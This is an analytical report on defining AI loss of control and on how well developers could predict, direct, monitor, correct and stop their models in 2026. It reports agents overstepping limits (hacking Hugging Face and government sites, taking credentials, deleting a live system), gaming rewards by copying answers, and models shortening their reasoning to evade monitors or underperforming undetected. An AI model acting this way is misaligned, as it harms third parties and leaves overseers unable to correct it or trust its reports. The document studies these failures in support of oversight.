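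*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* builds its definition on this scheme. It defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Steering seems a better test than prediction. The designer of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can stop the game. The coin experiment also showed that developers could not fully predict what their models had learned, so under a test based on prediction they would often have lost control before the model was finished.

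### Active and passive loss

Many losses of control involve no disobedience. The 2025 Safety Report distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same, and the decisions may then become too complex or opaque to check in practice. The report described passive loss as particularly little studied. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control mentions it only in a footnote, but the edition covers some of it under threats to human autonomy.

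Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and intelligence analysis about how to detect a loss of control. They found that people check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give up. An investigator looking only for suspicious behaviour by the AI would miss this, because the change is in how people behave.

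Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. Accidental loss includes long dependence on AI and groups of AI systems that interact too quickly for people to step in. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, suit accidental loss because cutting the connection between the systems stops the trouble. An adversary adapts, so people may have to escalate their response step by step. Gruetzemacher uses the Safety Report's definition but includes the kind of over-reliance that the 2026 edition sets aside, which shows how open the wording is to interpretation.

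The definitions also differ on whether AI has to gain what people lose. Aguirre describes loss of control as an inversion, in which AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption can deprive people of control without giving it to anyone.

### The engineering view

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have a more general account of how control fails. Barrett and colleagues apply one version of it, called System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), to AI. In STAMP, a system consists of controllers and the processes they control. Controllers send commands to the processes and receive feedback from them, and must keep the system within limits known as safety constraints. On this view, the controllers have lost control if the system goes outside these limits, so any resulting accident involves a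 loss of control.

The associated method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order drugs, with the constraint that it must never order more than a week's supply without a pharmacist's approval. The pharmacist's power to block an order can go wrong in four ways: she may fail to block a dangerous order, block one that patients need, act too late, or keep a block in place for too long or too short a time. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, since AI can act much faster than people. The analyst then looks for causes. The pharmacist's understanding of what the agent does may be out of date, or the message asking for her approval may be delayed. The agent may also have goals of its own and obey her only when her commands don't interfere with them. But the hospital can also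 lose control when every part works as its designers intended.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI company whose agents write code for its own systems. They say the company has lost control if its staff can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They found fairly detailed accounts of monitoring and access restrictions in public documents. They also found mention of someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but of nobody with the authority to reduce it. They note that such people may exist without the public knowing, but if they don't, the company never had this part of control and so can't lose it.

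The engineering view normally treats loss of control as a dangerous condition that may lead to harm. But Barrett and colleagues also report Gomez's (2025) opinion that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm whatever happens afterwards.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Whose control? | Over what? | How much must they lose? | Must it be irreversible? | What prior control does it assume? |
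|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Anyone's | General-purpose AI systems | All of it | No clear way back | Some, since systems "come to" operate outside it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's | General-purpose AI systems | All of it | Reversal is impossible or extremely costly | Some, since people would be "regaining" it |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Humans' | Advanced AI systems | All of it | No clear way back | Some |
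| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Humans' | A model | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut it down | No | That ability |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Designers' and operators' | An AI system | One departure from instructions may be enough | No | Instructions or rules, which need not have been effective |
| Stix and colleagues | Not specified | An AI system and the harm it causes | Enough for damage on a national scale | Only for strict loss | Not specified |
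| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Developers' | A system's behaviour | Reliable prediction or steering | No | Reliable prediction or steering |
| Barrett and colleagues | The controller's, whoever that is | A system that contains AI | Enough to break a safety constraint | No | Controls that kept the system within its constraints |
| Carlucci and colleagues | A company's human controllers | Changes AI makes to code and infrastructure | The ability to limit, check, undo or stop them in time | No | That ability |
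| Passive loss | People who rely on AI | Decisions they have delegated | Meaningful oversight | No, though it may be hard to reverse | Some ability to make or check the decisions |

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how much these definitions differ. In the first, an engineer at a travel company tells an AI agent to leave the customer database alone, but the agent deletes it. She stops the agent within two minutes and restores the data from a backup by lunchtime.

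The company lost control for two minutes on the engineering view, because the agent broke a safety constraint. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also appears to cover the case, since the agent acted against its instructions. The case was not a loss of control under either edition of the Safety Report, because the engineer easily regained control. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation. The EU Code's definition covers it only if failing to direct a model is enough, and even then the harm is too small to be a systemic risk.

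Without the backup, the agent would have behaved the same way, but the engineer could not have reversed the damage. If the harm to the company was serious enough, the incident might then have met Carlucci and colleagues' test for loss of control. Some real cases fall between these two outcomes. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

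In the second case, a bank uses an AI model to approve loans, detect fraud and settle payments. Over ten years it has laid off everyone who could do this work without the model, and nobody at the bank understands how the model reaches its decisions. The model has never disobeyed an instruction. The directors could switch it off at any time, but the bank would then have to close.

This is a clear example of passive loss, but most of the other definitions fit it poorly. It falls outside the 2026 Safety Report's chosen scope, although "extremely costly" describes the bank's position well. The EU Code's definition probably doesn't apply while the directors can still shut the model down, unless an ability they can't realistically use doesn't count. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their study because its effects are uncertain, and nothing in this case has caused any damage yet.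 On the engineering view, whether the bank is in control depends on which constraints someone wrote down. If one was that the bank must be able to operate for a week without the model, the bank has already broken it, but if the only one was that payments must arrive on time, the bank is still in control.

In the third case, an AI system copies itself onto thousands of computers in dozens of countries and makes new copies faster than anyone can delete the old ones. So far it has only used some spare computing power.

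The definitions in both editions of the Safety Report cover this case. The EU Code's definition does too, though its requirement of a significant market effect might exclude it. The case doesn't fit Apollo's grades. Its damage is well below $1.4 billion, which makes it a deviation, but deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. It is as persistent as a strict loss, but nobody has been hurt. Under other definitions, whether the case counts as a loss of control depends on how dangerous it is. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, refers to systems outside anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks". Whether the copying system meets that description depends on what the copies might do next, which may be impossible to know.

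Whether people could change course depends on what they could still do and what they would have to give up to do it. Neither a system's obedience nor the damage it has done so far is a reliable guide to this. The travel company's agent disobeyed but was easy to stop, whereas the bank can't do without its model, even though the model follows instructions.

### How much control do the definitions assume?

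A system can operate outside anyone's control even if nobody ever had complete control of it. For example, a developer might be able to shut down a model but not predict its answers. If the model then spreads so far that the developer can no longer shut it down, the developer has lost its only effective form of control, and the model fits the Safety Report's definition. Taken alone, the phrase "outside of anyone's control" would also cover a system that nobody had ever controlled, although "regain" ordinarily implies that someone once had control.

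The EU Code's wording assumes an earlier ability, since people can't lose an ability they never had. But the ability is fairly modest, and one can check for it model by model. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can normally shut it down, so it could lose that ability. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down other people's copies, but each user can still switch off their own.

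Lee's claim that we never had control therefore affects these definitions differently depending on what he means. If he means that nobody ever had complete control, he may well be right, but none of the definitions in the table assumes that anybody did. If he means that nobody ever had any control over AI systems, the EU Code's definition would not apply to anything, while the Safety Report's central condition, that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, would already be true of every AI system in use.

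## How much control do developers have over today's AI systems?

The EU Code's definition of loss of control presupposes that people can reliably direct, modify and shut down a model. To judge how far developers can do this today, it helps to split control into five abilities: predicting what a system will do, directing it, noticing when it departs from its instructions, correcting it, and stopping or recalling it. A developer can have one of these without another. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could stop its agents but didn't know for more than a week that it needed to.

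Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI, which published long accounts of its newest models and its accidents. The company ran many of the tests itself and has a commercial interest in good results, so its unflattering figures are more trustworthy than its flattering ones.

### Predicting what a system will do

A programmer who wants to know why ordinary software did something can read the code. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even the developers of general-purpose AI models often can't explain a model's behaviour, predict specific failures, or show that those failures won't occur. Developers can, however, estimate how often a model will misbehave on a familiar kind of task.

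OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour before releasing it, then its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's report on the model's testing, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes the method. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn. Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol then each produced a new final turn. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, so neither model was working on live systems. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

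Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about 6 per 10,000 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read workplace chat messages without clear permission. OpenAI can use such figures to estimate how many similar cases will occur, but not which tasks will produce them. Car insurers face a similar uncertainty about accidents, which they can tolerate because no single accident ruins them.

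The forecast's accuracy also depends on how closely the simulation resembles real work. When OpenAI had a model pick the genuine record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. More worryingly, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when its reasoning identifies a test, the forecast will be too optimistic. OpenAI dropped every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, and still found about 57 per cent fewer level-3 flags for Astra than for Sol. But this check misses any awareness absent from the written reasoning.

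Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41 per cent of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Because of this, and because it had little time for testing, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Test awareness had also made it hard for Apollo to draw conclusions about Claude.

A model's behavior is hardest to predict in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI reported that in its cybersecurity tests, Sol could find weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. In July 2026, Sol took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which Hugging Face described as "end to end". This does not contradict the test results, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack and Hugging Face may not count as well defended. Still, the results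 gave outsiders little reason to expect the attack.

### Directing it

Directing a system means getting it to follow instructions and stay within the limits its operators set. OpenAI's tests show a large improvement from Sol to Astra.

| What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer's veto | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
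| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions found on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in workplace software, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The test with the planted target most resembles what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the models the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and put a second copy of each answer in a part of the test equipment that the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that equipment in more than half of its runs, while Astra never did and solved 1.3 per cent of the problems honestly. OpenAI designed this test after the July attack. The company's training penalises cheating on other tasks, but it says it did not build training exercises to match this test. If so, the fact that Astra never attacked the equipment probably reflects something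 more general than practice on this test.

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult and ran several without the models' normal safeguards, so customers should see lower failure rates. But as OpenAI points out, a score of zero means only that the test found no failures. And 19 per cent is a high rate of ignored warnings, even if most of them concerned low-stakes matters.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra's behavior depended heavily on how the operator worded its limits. In the institute's simulated hacking tests, someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In Yampolskiy's terms, Astra did well under explicit control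 but was less dependable under implicit control, where a system has to use common sense about what an order leaves out. Operators who rely on explicit control would have to think of every important limit in advance.

The Institute doesn't yet know how far these results apply outside a simulation, because Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake. But the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. According to an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu's office, the Institute also reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code.

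Outsiders can also redirect an AI system. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow those instructions instead of its user's. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra, down from 27 per cent against Sol. That is still a serious weakness in an agent that reads thousands of strangers' web pages.

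New models don't always follow directions better than the ones before them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. Astra then did much better than GPT-5.6, but its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in some respects. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Developers can direct their models most of the time, and can make them much better at following directions when they work on it, but they can't yet count on the next model keeping that improvement.

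### Noticing when it departs from its instructions

The attack on Hugging Face began during tests of AI models' hacking ability. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, OpenAI later explained, and the main one was a research model that the company used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating through an improvised channel and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

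According to the blogger Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had told the police about the attack but did not know whose agent it was. On 19 July, agents broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems and read stored credentials, including some for its security monitoring. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and said so publicly the next day.

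OpenAI had therefore seen several of the relevant facts weeks before anyone there understood what they meant. It has since accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hugging Face knew nothing about the test but shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realised whose they were.

Other companies had similar surprises. The Korea Times reported that three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model) hacked into three organisations during testing, and that Meta disclosed a comparable case in early August. The news agency Anadolu reported that the earliest of Anthropic's tests took place in April, about three months before the company disclosed the breaches.

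In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had done things nobody had asked them to do. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two cases. Agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data but gathered only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. According to Rai, an experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database.

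By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company has been reviewing its models' activity since the July attack, so the total partly reflects a more thorough search, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. Even so, the total suggests that OpenAI missed a lot of unauthorised activity when it happened.

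OpenAI now monitors far more than it used to. An automated system monitors every task in which Astra uses tools, both inside the company and among customers, and for internal work it alerts people who can stop the task. The system checks the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behavior. They are less useful for detecting when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, because the result looks the same as when it tries and fails.

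The chain of thought is becoming less informative, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was present, it sometimes shortened its reasoning enough to escape a monitor that read only that reasoning. When they instructed it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade its monitors, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra is harder to monitor. If later models continue the trend, it expects to soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

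METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that AI agents could have exploited a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Of the five abilities, noticing failed most clearly in 2026. Developers have improved it by monitoring more of what their systems do, but the systems' reasoning now reveals less. It is also unclear whether the people who receive the alerts can judge them well.

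### Correcting it

The easiest way to correct a model is to go back to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days, which was easier because many users could see the fault and the previous version was still available.

Removing an unwanted tendency from a model is harder, since a developer has to do it indirectly, through training. Training can also create the tendency. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some of them were rewarded for it, so OpenAI had accidentally strengthened some of the behaviour it later had to correct. Axios reported that one agent was supposed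 to recreate a program but broke into the original, copied the answer and got full credit.

The comparison of Sol with Astra suggests that it then corrected much of this. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none, and Astra made false or misleading statements about coding work at about a quarter of Sol's rate. In the simulation of employees' tasks, most kinds of misbehaviour also became rarer, but the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

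GPT-6.1 Astra shows the limits of this method. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the newer model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the decision and quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had fallen short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it told users about its work. OpenAI had just improved the same kinds of behaviour in Astra.

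The decision can be read as evidence of control or of a lack of it. OpenAI acted responsibly by testing the model and giving up a planned October launch when it found the faults, so it had control over the release. But it did not have enough control over the model to fix those faults in time.

Developers can correct a released product quickly if they still run it and have something better to replace it with. They can often reduce a particular fault through training, but it may return in the next model, or another fault may get worse.

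### Stopping or recalling it

In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped parts of its own work. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It also permanently withdrew one model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated the unreleased research model that had played a key role in the attack.

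Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Condon reported the pause on 26 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites. OpenAI later said, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have begun around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

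OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It also improved its shutdown systems. The company has since resumed releasing models. MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching ChatGPT subscribers.

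None of these accounts describes a model that kept running after OpenAI tried to stop it. The Safety Report describes laboratory experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, but the pauses are better evidence of how much control companies had in practice.

Being able to stop a system is little use to a company that doesn't know when to stop it or doesn't want to. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have ended the test but let it continue. Companies also face commercial pressure not to stop. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a company that refused to release its next system until it had solved the problem of control would go out of business. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a company can survive stopping alone for two weeks, but not that it could survive stopping for a year. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

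To stop a model, a company must also control the computers that run it. In February 2026, the Safety Report judged that models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves elsewhere, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. It illustrated this with tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both are much older than the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the tests are no longer good evidence for the judgement, though it may still be right.

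An open-weight model can run outside its developer's control without escaping, because the developer gives the files away. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version in April 2025 but could not have made anyone switch to it. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra would not work on an open-weight model either, because it depends on the model running where OpenAI can watch it.

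Developers can exercise this kind of control over these models only before release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed an open-weight model. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that the company wanted more safety tests first because it could not retract the weights after release.

The problem grows as open-weight models improve. If they stay 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, ones with roughly the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face would become available to download between October 2026 and July 2027. This might happen somewhat later, since the main model in the attack was never on sale. Any developer that publishes such a model will be unable to switch it off everywhere, as OpenAI did with its research model.

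### Misconfigured tests or early loss of control?

The milder of two common readings of the 2026 incidents is that they were badly set-up tests. The models were attempting hacking exercises, under reduced safeguards, in an environment with an unintended way out. OpenAI said the models had acted only to solve the problem in front of them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. If this reading is right, developers mostly need better test environments.

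The other reading is that people have begun to lose control. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels presents the attack on Hugging Face as something experts had not expected for decades, if ever. He draws on Russell, who thinks AI systems are now capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not those objectives match what people want. But Russell, as Gardels quotes him, is more careful than the headline. He distinguishes the point at which "we no longer have a say in what happens" from an earlier point, when less time remains before that happens than we need to learn how to control such systems. He says most of the people he talks to believe we have passed the earlier point, which is as much a forecast about research as a description of the incidents.

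People still had some control in July. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible. But the milder reading explains less than it seems to. The absence of malice is not very reassuring, since many warnings about AI concern systems that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted. A configuration error explains how the agents could get out, but not why they went on to attack another company's servers. The agents on the government websites were searching for information when they exceeded their instructions, and nobody has described that work as a hacking exercise. In September, after two months of tightened security, another error let another model onto the internet. Large organisations often make configuration errors, so safeguards that depend on avoiding them aren't very strong.

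To cause a loss of control, AI systems would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans, and prevent people from taking countermeasures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that these abilities were "not at levels that would enable loss of control". It also said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of what they were doing. That finding looks dated after an attack in July in which, by Dubach's count, agents took 17,613 recorded actions over several days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated the report's overall conclusion in August, but it cited the report, so it isn't a fresh assessment made after the attack.

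The conclusion still seems right under the report's strict definition, because the agents could not prevent countermeasures and people regained control without intolerable losses. The first to do so were Hugging Face staff, who had no part in the test and did not know whose agents they were shutting out.

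## Does a human in the loop have control?

Companies and governments often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a person "in the loop", so that a system can't act until the person approves, or "on the loop", so that the person watches and can step in. Both arrangements give someone a veto, but a veto gives control only if the person would use it when it mattered. OpenAI's staff had a veto before the attack on Hugging Face and did not use it.

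To find out whether an engineer who reviews an AI's proposals is in control, someone would have to slip in some bad ones and see what she does. The number of proposals she rejects doesn't settle it. An engineer who approves everything may still be in control, like Frankfurt's coasting driver, if everything she sees is fine and she would catch anything that wasn't. Another may reject one proposal in ten for untidy formatting and miss the one that deletes the customer database.

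### How a veto becomes a formality

Amazon requires its junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior colleague sign off AI-assisted software changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. If an engineer has to approve every change an AI agent makes, and the agent proposes 200 in an eight-hour day, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each without a break, and less if the agent is faster. Soldiers face the same time pressure when software shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds, and produces many more potential targets for them to approve.

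Extra time helps the engineer only if she can find out what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that nobody can meaningfully review an AI model's changes to a complex software system in real time, because even the people developing such systems often don't understand a change's effects. A three-line change may look harmless but break a payment service that another team runs. If the engineer relies on the agent's summary, her information comes from the system she is supposed to be checking.

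She is also under pressure to approve. She can approve a change with one click, but to reject it she has to give a reason and hold up a colleague. If her rejection prevents an accident, probably nobody will know. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person just to tick a box, in a process that leaves no real room for the person's judgement. They also agree with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker that organisations blame accidents on complacency when they should admit that their safety goals conflict with their operational ones. For example, a bonus that depends on how many changes go out each week rewards an engineer for putting output ahead of safety.

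### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The engineer also needs skill, which automation can take away. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in industrial plants, where computers were taking over routine control of machinery.

She begins with the designer, who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble. The designer also leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate, which may be an arbitrary set. The operator mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

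Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process to a new target level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Something has probably gone wrong when the operator takes over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

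The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer immediately has very little information to act on. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by doing it, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The same could happen in software. Today's senior reviewers learned by writing code, and a company that hires people only to approve an agent's code will eventually run out of such reviewers. This is one route to passive loss of control.

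Watching is no easier, since vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

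Bainbridge thought the next irony was more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly, which she called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors more quickly than he can, he can't check each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough for the job.

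Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so Bainbridge's "impossible" is too strong for some kinds of work. An engineer who could not have written a sorting program can still confirm that it puts a list in order. Bainbridge's point holds where checking a decision means making it again, or where the reviewer doesn't know what to test for.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because their operators get the least practice.

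### What people do when the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. In an experiment at Volvo Cars mentioned in The Straits Times, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people do something similar with a chatbot. The Wharton researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who each answered seven puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

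In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer to a puzzle or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

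| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8 per cent figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong, so some of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. Comparing the groups is more reliable, because Shaw and Nave assigned people at random. Wrong advice reduced correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, even with the puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot included. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident. Their confidence averaged 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, and did not fall significantly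 as they met more wrong answers.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut correct answers from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. It also lowered scores among people who used the chatbot regularly, whether its advice was right or wrong. But Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence in that experiment that hurried people were worse at telling good advice from bad. When they pooled all three experiments, time pressure seemed to increase surrender, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

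Deferring to the chatbot could be reasonable. Based on the first experiment's figures, people with the chatbot would do better on average than people without it if it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the puzzles, assuming they used it as the participants did. But someone can gain accuracy and lose control at the same time. The participants had full authority over what they submitted, yet their scores rose and fell with instructions that the experimenters wrote and they could not see.

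These were puzzles with small stakes, and the participants weren't professionals reviewing their own field. An engineer who will have to fix any damage a change causes may check it more carefully, but she may also have many other changes to approve.

### Meaningful human control

A person's approval may not be enough for control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", to give a precise sense to a phrase that diplomats and campaigners were using about autonomous weapons.

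*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and to the facts that bear on them. If there is a good reason not to act, the system's behaviour should change. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action.

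Suppose the engineer works for an online pharmacy, and her manager asks the agent to speed up the page where patients order medicines. The agent finds that the page takes two seconds to compare each new prescription with the patient's other drugs, and it removes the comparison. Every automated test passes because none covers dangerous combinations. The agent's summary describes the deleted code as redundant, and the engineer approves the change in two minutes.

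The pharmacy had a reason to make the page faster and a much stronger reason to avoid harming patients. The agent's change responded only to the first, so tracking fails. The engineer's approval doesn't fix this, because she would have approved the change whether or not the deleted code protected patients. The pharmacy could restore tracking without asking her to read faster, either by adding a test that fails whenever a dangerous combination gets through or by blocking changes to safety checks until a pharmacist agrees.

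Tracing fails even though the engineer's name is on the approval, because the understanding it requires is scattered among three people. The engineer did not know what the deleted code was for or how often the agent mislabels things as redundant. The agent's developer may know about that tendency but knows nothing about this pharmacy. The manager knows how little time the engineer has, and set the pace. To satisfy tracing, the pharmacy would need someone who understands both the agent and the medicines, and who can slow the process down.

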